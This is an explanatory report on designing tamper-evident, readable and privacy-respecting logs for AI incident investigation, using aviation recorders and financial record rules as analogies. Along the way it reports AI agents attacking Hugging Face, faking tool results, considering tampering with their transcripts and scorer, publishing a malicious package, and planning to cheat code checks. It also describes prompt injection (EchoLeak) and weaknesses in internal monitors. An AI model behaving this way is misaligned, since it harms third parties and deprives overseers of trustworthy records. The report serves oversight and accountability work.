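|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The operator signs each root with a secret key and gives out copies | Whoever holds the key, often the operator |
| Transparency log | An organisation adds the root to a public list that only grows | The organisation that runs the list |
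| Timestamping authority | An outside body signs the root together with the time it arrived | That body |
| Public blockchain | Many computers store the root in a shared ledger | No single body, but the network has to keep running and stay unaltered |

A signed digest is the weakest of these against a dishonest operator, who can alter the log and sign a new digest. It works only if someone else received the original digest before the log was altered. Amazon's cloud service offers signed digests for its customers' activity logs. They can help a customer detect changes made by an intruder, but are less useful for detecting changes made by Amazon.

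A transparency log or a timestamping authority solves that problem if both sides of a dispute accept the body that runs it. Browser makers already rely on transparency logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. With the blockchain, nobody has to agree on a body beforehand, which could matter if the train assistant's provider and a railway in another country disagreed about who had authorised a purchase.

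Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. They did not test their system against either. A blockchain seems unnecessary for an AI service that answers to a known regulator. The provider could send the regulator one root an hour, which would total about 280 kilobytes a year.

### A recorder that somebody else has sealed

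An unbroken hash chain doesn't show which software wrote it. If an operator tells a regulator that it runs an audited model with all its safety filters on, but actually runs a different model, the log can be correctly signed and still describe the wrong system. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes for itself. On this argument, a flight recorder is more trustworthy because parties other than the operator build it, seal it and control how it is opened.

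Hardware attestation is meant to give a computer a similar seal. It uses a security chip that contains a secret key put there by the chip's maker. As the computer starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a register on the chip. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on all the software the computer loaded and the order in which it loaded it.

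An outside verifier then sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs that number together with the register's value, and the verifier compares the value with the one the approved software would produce. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer from when the approved software was running. Sokolov also has the chip sign a hash of the agent's recorded action, which ties that action to the state of the machine.

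Sokolov tried four cases:

- With the approved setup, the verifier accepted the answer.
- When the fingerprint standing in for the model changed, the verifier reported a mismatch.
- When the operator replayed an old answer, the verifier rejected it as out of date.
- When somebody attached a false outcome to a valid answer, the check failed.

The experiment used a software imitation of the chip and a short piece of data in place of a real model file, so it shows that the steps work together but not that they would withstand an attack. A real version would shift trust to the chip's maker and the verifier. The operator would also have the chip in its own building, which would give it more opportunity to tamper than a remote attacker has. Even approved software can record false information, as it would have done with the tool results that agents faked in July.

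Attestation could still let investigators answer some questions without asking the company. Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one unreleased research model, but they could not rule out small contributions from other models. Signed evidence from the machines would have let them check which model produced each transcript.

Like an AI company that keeps its own logs, an airline owns and maintains its flight recorders. It also employs the pilots who can cut power to them. The recorder's independence comes partly from its seal, but at least as much from the investigators, who take the device to their own laboratory after an accident and don't need the airline's permission to read it.

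### What OpenAI let investigators see

METR needed OpenAI's permission to carry out the Hugging Face investigation. In late July 2026, before agreeing terms, METR published its view of what outside investigators need after an AI incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises these needs. OpenAI granted considerably narrower access than METR had described.

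| What METR recommended | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct them | About 1,300 transcripts, with no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
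| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six |

The agreement of 29 July limited Wijk and colleagues to seven questions. Six were similar to ones METR had proposed, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs would be effective.

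OpenAI also chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator rights over the internal server on the first date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on the second. These dates left out the earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the six days after 13 July in which agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The 13 July cut-off also made it harder to check the evidence from within the period. Agents could have altered the message board in the days just before OpenAI copied it, and the investigators had no transcripts from those days.

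The transcripts did not include timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within its time and computing limits. The investigators estimated the timestamps with their own method, which they checked against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. An investigator with direct access to the logs might not have needed to estimate them.

The lack of access to the main model probably hindered METR more. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it even to its own researchers. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from rerunning the model from chosen points in the transcripts, the method that helped change Anthropic's mind about its own incidents.

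Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30, and they paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. The investigators write in the published report that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, apart from noted exceptions, including information about how the main model was trained and used.

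### Was the investigation independent?

Critics of these terms argued that a company should not be able to choose the questions, set the dates and edit the answers, and then call the result independent. They pointed out that METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Some wanted a law giving investigators powers like the NTSB's after any sufficiently serious incident. One argued that METR should have withdrawn when it could not get the records of how the agents' cooperation began.

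Wijk and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem in their report. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. They write that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their substantive claims. METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

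Some evidence also favours OpenAI. It invited the investigators back twice and supplied many more transcripts when they found gaps. Withdrawing after the first visit would have left the public with only the company's account. But the investigators depended on OpenAI's consent. If it had declined to extend the visit, they could have reported the gaps but not filled them.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Such an adviser may see more than METR did, but its client is the company under investigation.

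### Anthropic's agreement and what it left out

In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

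Anthropic also published the full transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package. This helps outside scrutiny more than any promise about access, because anyone can now check Anthropic's reading of that run, and the company can't quietly change a file that thousands of people may have copied. Publishing a customer's session would be much harder.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's for its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto the publication of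 METR's conclusions.

Under these two conditions, an investigator can be free to publish its conclusions but unable to include the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, although it concerns the pace of research rather than an incident. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

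METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it, so the report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. This is far better than a silent cut because readers can see roughly how much is missing. But they still have to trust METR's interpretation, which matters because METR says much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version and say whether it supports the published one. Neither company's arrangement appears to provide for this.

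Outsiders can also examine the recording systems before anything goes wrong. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour after attacking it for three weeks, much longer than the six days METR had for the incident itself.

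### Logs that belong to the victim

Hugging Face had its own record of the July attack, and OpenAI could neither edit it nor decide who read it. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The record would have existed even if OpenAI had never discovered this or had chosen not to disclose it.

Hugging Face's record has already served as a check on OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts that the agents lost their access that day. This agreement is valuable because the two records came from different companies with different interests.

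Investigators could also use a victim's log to look for withheld sessions, by tracing the actions in it back to the operator's transcripts. Wijk and colleagues traced messages from the agents' board in this way, but OpenAI had supplied the copy of the board. OpenAI would not have controlled a sample of actions from Hugging Face's log. If the operator had withheld sessions containing 5% of the actions, a random sample of 60 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of those actions.

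An unmatched action would not prove that OpenAI had hidden anything, because resets had erased a small part of the agents' activity and some actions would have had no match even if the company had handed over every file. The investigators would have to check when the gaps occurred. Scattered gaps at the times of known resets would be no cause for suspicion, but the absence of every session from one afternoon would need an explanation.

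Victims' logs are least useful when the victim is small or, like the two organisations Anthropic contacted in July, unaware of the intrusion. A victim may also not want to share a log that reveals its poor security. Investigators therefore can't count on having victims' logs, and someone other than the operator may need to hold a copy of the operator's log.

### An outside custodian

US financial regulation has required something close to this for decades. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers and dealers to keep business messages for three years and their main ledgers for six. A firm that keeps electronic records must either store them in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate the original after any change.

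The rule also addresses the risk that a firm will withhold its records. A firm that kept records only in electronic form previously had to appoint an outside party that could access and download them. That party promised the SEC in writing that it would supply the records if the firm failed to. Since 2023, a firm has been able to appoint one of its own senior executives instead, which makes compliance easier but the arrangement less independent. An outside company that stores a firm's records must generally promise the SEC in writing that it will help examine them.

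The undertaking is the part most worth copying for AI services. The broker pays the outside party and can replace it, so the outside party has a reason to please the broker, but the outside party also owes a duty directly to the regulator. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent, since it leaves the logs with the provider and the organisation that uses the system.

An AI provider could give a custodian either a full copy of its logs or only their hashes. By the earlier estimate, storing a second copy of a year's text from a service with a billion exchanges a day would cost about $29,000 a month. Privacy would be a harder problem, because a second organisation would hold everyone's conversations, even if encrypted. A year of hashes, at 32 gigabytes a day, would cost about $230 a month to store. The custodian could use them to detect altered or missing records, but not to restore them.

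A full copy is worth the extra risk for agents that can spend money, run code or access outside systems, because an operator would have the most reason to delete the records of those sessions. The hashes are probably enough for ordinary chats.

A custodian still receives only what the operator sends. In December 2021, JPMorgan's US securities business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because its staff had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps, and the firm had not kept those messages, which never reached its archive. An AI operator could similarly route some of its traffic around the recorder. To notice this, a custodian would need records from somewhere else, such as the victims' logs or the provider's bills for computing time.

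## What must a log contain, and in what format, for outsiders to read it?

A custodian could hold a complete and unaltered log that nobody outside the company can interpret. To prevent this, an operator needs to publish a readout format, a specification that lets outsiders decode and interpret a record. Aviation has worked on this problem for decades, because a flight data recorder (FDR) stores little except unlabelled numbers. Most of an AI log is ordinary text, so it looks easier to interpret than it is. An investigator can read every word of a transcript and still not know which version of the model wrote it, what was on a web page when the agent clicked on it, or whether the software had already cut part of the conversation.

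### How investigators turn bits into airspeed

Most FDRs follow ARINC 717, a standard from the airline industry body ARINC. A data-collecting unit sends the recorder a stream of 12-bit words (strings of twelve ones and zeros). The words come in one-second groups, and four groups make a frame. The first word of each group normally holds a fixed pattern so software can find where the group begins. The current edition, ARINC's *Flight Data Acquisition and Recording System* (2011), allows up to 1,024 words per second.

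According to the FAA's *Airworthiness and Operational Approval of Digital Flight Data Recorder Systems* (2010), ARINC 717 provides only a framework for arranging the data. It does not define what each word means. Whoever sets up the system decides where each measurement goes and lists the choices in a data frame layout document.

BEA's *Flight Data Recorder Read-Out*, a 2005 study by the French investigation bureau, reproduces one such entry. Airspeed occupies all 12 bits of word 19 in every group, and the reader multiplies that number by 0.25006 to get knots. If word 19 contains 010010110000, which is 1,200 in decimal, the aircraft was flying at about 300 knots. Without the document, nobody could tell whether those 12 bits stood for a speed, an altitude or an engine temperature.

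Leaving out the labels keeps the recording small. At 256 words per second, 25 hours of data take up about 35 megabytes. But the recording can become unusable if the airline loses the document that describes its layout. In 2000, BEA investigated an event involving a foreign airline that had no such document. BEA obtained a list of the measurements and their positions, but not the conversion equations, and could not analyse the data. A year later, a French airline could not supply its document at first because the only person with access was on holiday. Of 20 French airlines that BEA surveyed, 11 had complete documents for their whole fleet.

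Incorrect decoding documentation can do more harm than missing documentation, because the decoded values may look plausible. One airline's engines repeatedly exceeded their temperature limit over a summer, but its routine analysis of recorder data found nothing. An error in the conversion equation, which someone eventually noticed by chance, had produced take-off temperatures of around 700 degrees Celsius, when normal values were around 950.

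Regulators therefore ask for the documents before an incident occurs. The UK regulator expects a layout document and conversion data to be available before it certifies an individual aircraft, according to CAA's *Approval, Operational Serviceability and Readout of Aircraft Flight Recorders* (2023). In the United States, the FAA circular describes how installers should check each equation against known values and requires a correlation of at least 0.99.

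The documents also have a standard electronic form. Aviation Today's *Say Hello to FRED* (2004) traces it to engineers at Transport Canada, who proposed a file that replay software could load directly. The latest version, ARINC's *Flight Recorder Electronic Documentation (FRED)* (2025), is meant for exchange between manufacturers, airlines and government agencies.

### What each part of an AI log can reveal

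An agent that uses a browser often acts by clicking on a point on the screen. A log entry that records only a click 812 pixels across and 440 down doesn't show what the agent clicked, just as word 19 can't be interpreted without its layout document. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend translating these events into meaningful ones, such as "clicked on the approve button". The log should also keep an image of the page so that an investigator can check the translation.

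Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three kinds, which can help decide what else a log needs. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools or information in a particular session. Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The term "cognitive errors" describes visible mistakes and does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

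Suppose the train assistant buys a ticket for Saturday instead of Friday. The table applies Ezell and colleagues' list of information to this case, with invented findings.

| Information in the log | What it might reveal | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's standing instructions | An instruction to choose the cheapest day | System |
| User's request | The user asked for "the end of the week" | Contextual |
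| Outside content, such as web pages | The railway's page gave the wrong date, or hid an instruction to the agent | Contextual |
| Logs of the software around the model | The software cut off the page before the Friday trains | System |
| Chain of thought | The model confused the dates of departure and arrival | Any |
| Tool calls and final answer | The model asked for Saturday after reading the correct timetable | Any |
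| Change log | The mistake became common after an update | System |
| Exact model version and settings | The mistake recurs when engineers rerun the session | Any |
| Tool version, state and errors | The basket already held a Saturday ticket from an earlier session | Contextual |

The change log matters because even the developer may not know why a model's behaviour has changed. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined to cause the problem. Outsiders can test such an explanation only if the records show which changes were active in each session.

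A tool's state is easy to overlook because it may never appear in the text the model reads. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a shopping basket and say the log should include its contents before, during and after the agent uses it. They also want the log to record how the agent got access to each tool, for instance with the user's password or through an account the agent created.

Pustozerova and colleagues add several items that matter when an attacker is involved:

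- **Memory.** The log should include everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory, since an attacker may have planted instructions there. A version number is enough for a document that has one and that the agent can't change. Otherwise the log needs the full text.
- **Identity.** An agent may act with the user's permissions or with its own, and this can change from one tool call to the next.
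- **Delegation.** Where one agent passes a task to another, the log should show who started the task and what authority came with it.
- **Autonomy.** The designers may have intended a person to approve every purchase, while in practice the user had switched approvals off. The log should record both.

A record of outcomes is a poor substitute for a detailed log. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue this in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, about tests that report only whether an agent passed or failed. An agent may take a shortcut or a dangerous action and still pass, or it may fail because of the software around the model. When they examined the logs of a test in which agents handle airline bookings, they found that one of the test's reliability scores had understated what the agents could do by nearly 50%.

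### Rerunning the model with the evidence changed

Investigators can do more than rerun a failed session unchanged. They can alter one piece of evidence and see whether the model acts differently, in four steps:

1. Pick a point in the transcript, usually just before a harmful action, and remove everything after it.
2. Change one thing in the remaining text, such as a tool result, or leave it alone for comparison.
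3. Have the same version of the model continue from there, many times.
4. Count how often it takes the harmful action with and without the change.

In 2026, Anthropic reran part of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The researchers started from action 67, where the model was about to commit to the plan, and added signs that the network was real, such as authentic-looking certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without the new evidence.

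A blunt statement that one machine was on the public internet worked better. The model never used the original route to publish the package in those reruns, although it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of them. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three turns came in between.

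Reruns can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it detected that the systems were real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so an investigator who had only the original transcript might have wrongly concluded that the model would reliably stop.

Investigators can rerun a model only if the operator kept the exact model file and settings and lets them use both. OpenAI did not do this for the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The operator must also have kept the full context, meaning all the text the model had in front of it at the point being rerun. This can differ from the conversation so far because, during long runs, the software replaces older text with a summary to make room. It did so twice in the Mythos 5 run, at around actions 870 and 1,690. Anthropic paused that run at various points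 and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost no answers acknowledged this shortly before the second summary, but about 40% did just after it. Investigators who had every original message but not the summaries would rerun the model with the wrong context.

Tool responses are harder to supply. The log contains the railway's reply to a search for Friday trains, but if the assistant searches for Sunday trains in a rerun, there is no recorded reply. Sending the rerun's requests to the real railway would return today's trains and could buy another ticket. Anthropic had a Claude model invent the missing results. Anthropic acknowledges that these can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, so the model being rerun may behave differently than it would have there. Starting a rerun halfway through also leaves the model's earlier misconduct in its context, which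 may encourage more of it.

The same input can give different results, and much of this variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. A number called the seed determines the sequence of random choices, so reusing it should repeat them. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include both.

Even with the same seed, rounding can make two runs diverge. Computers round the results of most calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits. In the standard arithmetic of most programming languages, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives a slightly larger total than adding 0.2 and 0.3 first. The order may depend on the server's hardware and on how many other users' requests it is processing at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can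 change which one the software picks, and that token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. If one token in 10,000 changed this way, a run of 30,000 tokens would have a 95% chance of diverging somewhere.

Reruns therefore estimate how often an outcome occurs, and even 100 reruns give only a rough figure. If 45 of them end in a harmful action, the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 55%.

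### Should the log include the chain of thought?

Ezell and colleagues would keep the chain of thought, because it can reveal false assumptions and plans that the actions alone do not. In a test they cite, an OpenAI model planned in its chain of thought to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. Another example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. These failures would need different fixes, and the chain of thought might help to tell them apart.

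The Agent Flight Recorder leaves it out. Bindschaedler and colleagues give three reasons:

- The form of the reasoning varies between providers and between versions of the same model, so it does not make a stable record.
- It may contain private information or the provider's trade secrets.
- The provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

Their recorder stores the action that the model proposed instead.

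The chain of thought is also uncertain evidence. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and they cite research in which training a model not to write about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own incidents. In July it relied on Mythos 5's repeated remarks that the internet was a simulation, and it later wrote that these did not justify such strong claims about the model's beliefs. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. The original chain of thought had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of the model's actions.

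But Anthropic could make that comparison only because it had kept the chain of thought. Misleading reasoning is still evidence, because investigators can test it against the actions and against reruns. The chain of thought is also part of the context an agent works from, so a log without it may not allow an accurate rerun. Generating it again would not recover the original.

The two positions suit different recorders, so they conflict less than they appear to. A business that runs an agent through a provider's programming interface may never receive the raw chain of thought, in which case its recorder can log little more than the proposed actions. The provider has the reasoning on its model server and can store it there, separately from the tool calls and with stricter rules about who may read it. Trade secrets are a good reason to restrict access, as OpenAI did when it limited how many passages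 METR could quote, but a weak reason to delete the only copy. The provider should keep the reasoning of agents that can spend money or run code.

### One tool call as a structured record

The Agent Flight Recorder divides each action into eight fields. The purchase of the £45 train ticket might look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intent | Buy one standard ticket to Leeds for Friday 11 December 2026, for no more than £50 |
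| Policy evaluation | Spending rule, version 12: ask the user |
| Human approval | Account holder approved "Buy this ticket for £45?" at 10:42:07 |
| Execution | The exact request sent to the railway's booking system |
| Effects | Booking confirmed, £45 charged, reference number returned |
| Context provenance | Fingerprint of the timetable page the agent had read; live system, not a test |
| Code provenance | Versions of the agent software and the booking tool |
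| Delegation provenance | Request came directly from the user, not from another agent |

The record shows separately what the model proposed, what the software sent and what the railway did. If the intent is for Friday and the executed request is for Saturday, the fault is in the software between the model and the railway. If both are for Friday and the confirmation is for Saturday, the railway made the mistake. A log containing only "ticket purchased" would not help an investigator tell these cases apart.

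The eight fields are not enough for a rerun because they omit the model's version and settings and store only fingerprints of the material the agent retrieved. An operator could add the version and settings, along with a reference to the matching place in the full transcript. An investigator could then find the important action in the short records and study it in the transcript.

JSON, a common text format for logs, allows the same number to be written in several ways, such as 45 and 45.0, and does not fix the order of the fields. People can read either version, but their hashes would differ, so a tamper check could raise a false alarm. The Agent Flight Recorder uses a stricter format in which the same contents always produce the same bytes.

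### Does structure make a log easier to search?

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by planting failures in simulated logs and searching for them in two ways. In one scenario, a malicious instruction in a document led an agent to take a destructive action. The researchers wanted to find the safety check that had evaluated this action.

The comparison measured precision, the share of search results that are correct. A text search for words associated with safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them correct (a precision of 0.013). A search of the structured records for the name of the relevant rule returned only the correct entry (1.0). When the question was whether another agent had delegated the action, the text search returned 13 entries, one of them correct (0.077), and the structured search returned no incorrect entries. The text search could not reconstruct the chain of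 events from the document to the harm, because the plain log had no links between entries.

The gap of 1.0 to 0.013 probably overstates the format's advantage in practice. The researchers invented the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they compared their format with a plain log, not a mature commercial system. They acknowledge both limits, and that some of the improvement may come from the search software they used. The comparison was also uneven, because the structured search specified one rule while the text search looked for any mention of a safety check. If the plain log contained the rule's name, a text search for it might have done much better.

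The result about links between entries is more persuasive, because better search terms can reduce false matches but can't recover a connection that the recorder never saved. An investigator can tell which web page led to a purchase only if the purchase record identifies the page.

### Standards for AI logs

AI logs do not yet have a standard equivalent to ARINC 717 and its layout documents for flight data. The closest widely used equivalent is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for records of what software is doing. Its conventions for generative AI, still experimental in 2025, gave standard names to details such as the model, its settings and the number of tokens, but made recording prompts and answers optional. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that such monitoring tools are designed for a cooperative operator that both produces and reads the records.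 They are meant for finding faults and do not by themselves give an outsider a reliable account of a dispute.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has published a draft format for agents' audit records. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe it as a JSON format with hash chains and optional signatures. The draft includes no test results and no way to show an investigator some entries while keeping the rest private. Such drafts are working documents, and many never become standards.

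The standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a more general document about logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which was also still a draft in 2025. Even a finished general standard would probably need a supplement for each service, just as ARINC 717 needs a layout document for each type of installation.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs but, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, does not prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Two companies could therefore both comply with the Act and still keep logs so different that no single program could read both.

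Standard names would solve only part of the problem, because people can use the same name for different things. BEA found an aircraft whose documentation used the name "terrain warning" for a field that recorded almost every type of warning from the system that alerts pilots when they are too close to the ground. A field called "blocked" in an AI log could likewise mean that the model refused, that a classifier stopped the answer or that a network fault prevented its delivery. The readout format should define each field, give its possible values and state when any definition changed.

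An AI provider could follow the UK aviation regulator's example and supply its readout format before it launches a service. It could include a sample session with invented data, so that an outsider could try to work out from the log alone what the agent did and in what order. This test would take a few days at most and expose missing definitions while the engineers who wrote the software were still available to fill them in.

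### When the log is too long for people to read

Even a well-documented log can be hard to use without timestamps, as METR found with the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues estimated when individual actions happened. Their estimates were good enough to show activity hour by hour but may contain small errors, which matter more when investigators need to know which of two agents acted first or to match an action to an entry in a victim's log.

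A timestamp takes up about eight bytes, so there is little reason to leave it out. Timestamps alone may not show the order of events, because clocks on different machines can show different times. The Agent Flight Recorder also numbers its entries, which helps establish the order, and it can mark tool calls that ran at the same time so that readers don't assume the first one recorded caused the next.

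The amount of text was a bigger problem for METR. If its 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, they would total 6.5 billion tokens, or nearly five billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to finish. AI models could read them once in about 16 minutes at the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, but would have needed nearly three hours at the original limit of 40 million. Most investigations need many readings with different questions.

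METR used $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript, although that sum also covered experiments and analysis of the message board. At that rate, examining all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's August search would have cost about $145 billion. Most of those transcripts were probably much shorter, but the comparison explains why Anthropic used Claude only on the 2% that a simpler scan had flagged. Structured fields make such a first scan cheaper and more accurate.

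The investigators also had trouble getting models to read the transcripts. OpenAI's safety classifiers for cyber misuse interfered at first, presumably because the transcripts were full of attacks. OpenAI then gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those classifiers. An outside investigator with an ordinary account might not be able to analyze such transcripts this way.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another AI reader review the case,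 and it suggested that the third reader's account might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

Results also depended on how the investigators worded their questions. The figure of about 20% for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts came from a narrow definition. Earlier searches used looser criteria, counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, and gave figures of around 50%. A percentage from an AI reader means little unless the report also gives the question and examples of what counted.

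Anthropic, which also relied heavily on AI graders, has more confidence in comparisons than in absolute rates. A grader that is too strict will probably be too strict about reruns both with and without the changed evidence, so the difference between them may still be accurate. Comparisons don't help when the investigator needs the number itself, such as how many agents tampered with their records. In those cases, people can read a random sample to estimate the grader's error rate. They can also plant a few known cases in the transcripts and see how many the grader finds. Both checks take time, and METR's investigators had trouble even with spot checks, because short extracts from the transcripts made little sense without the surrounding pages.

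## How can the conversations of millions of people be recorded without exposing them?

A log detailed enough to explain an incident also contains what people typed into the service and, if the service is an agent, much of what it read for them. Aviation reached a compromise on a similar problem: cockpit microphones record pilots, and in return the law limits who can hear the recordings and what they can use them for. Still, *Protection of Safety Information Sources*, a guidance text on aviation safety data, acknowledges that crews may see cockpit recording as an invasion of privacy that other professions do not face.

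### What the law promises pilots

US law forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit audio, but the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1114* requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. The agency releases them at a public hearing or, if there is none, when most of the other factual reports go into the public file. The published parts would probably include a pilot's remark about a failing engine but not a conversation about a divorce.

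The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1154* normally prevents litigants from obtaining a cockpit recording. A judge can make an exception after reviewing the recording in private, but only if the transcripts available to the litigant are not enough for a fair trial and the recording is necessary for one. The judge must then forbid any use outside the case, and must seal the recording if it becomes evidence. The FAA's own rules also bar the agency from using the recording to fine pilots or act against their licences.

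European Union law reserves cockpit recordings for safety investigations and protects private material unrelated to the accident. A court or another competent authority can order disclosure for a different purpose if it decides the benefits outweigh the harm to the current investigation and future ones. Even then, it may release only what is strictly necessary.

The worldwide rule from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a similar exception. In a manual on protecting investigation records, ICAO justifies these limits on the grounds that using the records for other purposes can make such information harder to obtain later.

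### Why pilots objected to 25 hours

The FAA received 114 submissions on its proposal for 25-hour voice recorders, and 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Some feared leaks, and others thought pilots would speak less freely if an employer might later misread their words. The second concern is also about safety, because a junior pilot has to be willing to tell the captain about a mistake. Several commenters expected a longer recording to expose crews to scrutiny over earlier flights unrelated to the incident.

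The old two-hour loop unintentionally protected pilots' privacy, because it recorded over most of a working day's audio before anyone could request it. A 25-hour loop can hold several flights, including some by crews who had no part in the incident.

IFALPA's *Use of Flight Recorders* (2023), a position paper from the international federation of pilots' associations, proposes recording only the current flight. It also proposes that ICAO remove the exception that lets national authorities release recordings for other purposes. Recording only the current flight would bring back the problem the longer loop was meant to solve, because an aircraft may fly several more times before anyone reports an incident.

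The pilots' strongest objection is that the law restricts the NTSB but does not stop airlines or others from disclosing a recording, as the president of ALPA, the largest US pilots' union, points out in Flying's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours*. In one case, after the NTSB had finished its investigation and returned the recording to Delta Air Lines, the audio reached a local television station, and viewers across the country heard it.

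The FAA replied that it has no authority over a recording once the airline has it back. It concluded that the need for evidence outweighed the privacy concerns about data under its own control, and told pilots to take their other concerns to the airlines. That leaves ALPA's objection unanswered, though British guidance partly addresses it. The UK CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.195(f)(1) Handling of flight recorder recordings* advises airlines to delete private passages from audio files as far as possible, leave private details out of transcripts, and keep evidence that the crew consented to the use of the recording.

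### Where the bargain fails for AI services

A cockpit recording captures the crew, whose work investigators want to understand. In an AI service the system does the work and the people recorded are its customers, so the closest equivalent in aviation would be a microphone at every passenger seat.

Pilots are also at work when the recorder runs. They know about it, are trained and paid for their responsibilities, and have unions that can negotiate over its use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump, a debt or a violent partner has none of this. They may have told nobody else, and may have chosen the chatbot for that reason.

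The worry about candour applies here too. A pilot who distrusts the recorder still has to fly the aircraft, but a user who distrusts the log can decide not to ask, or can move to a service that keeps no records and has weaker safeguards, and neither choice makes people safer.

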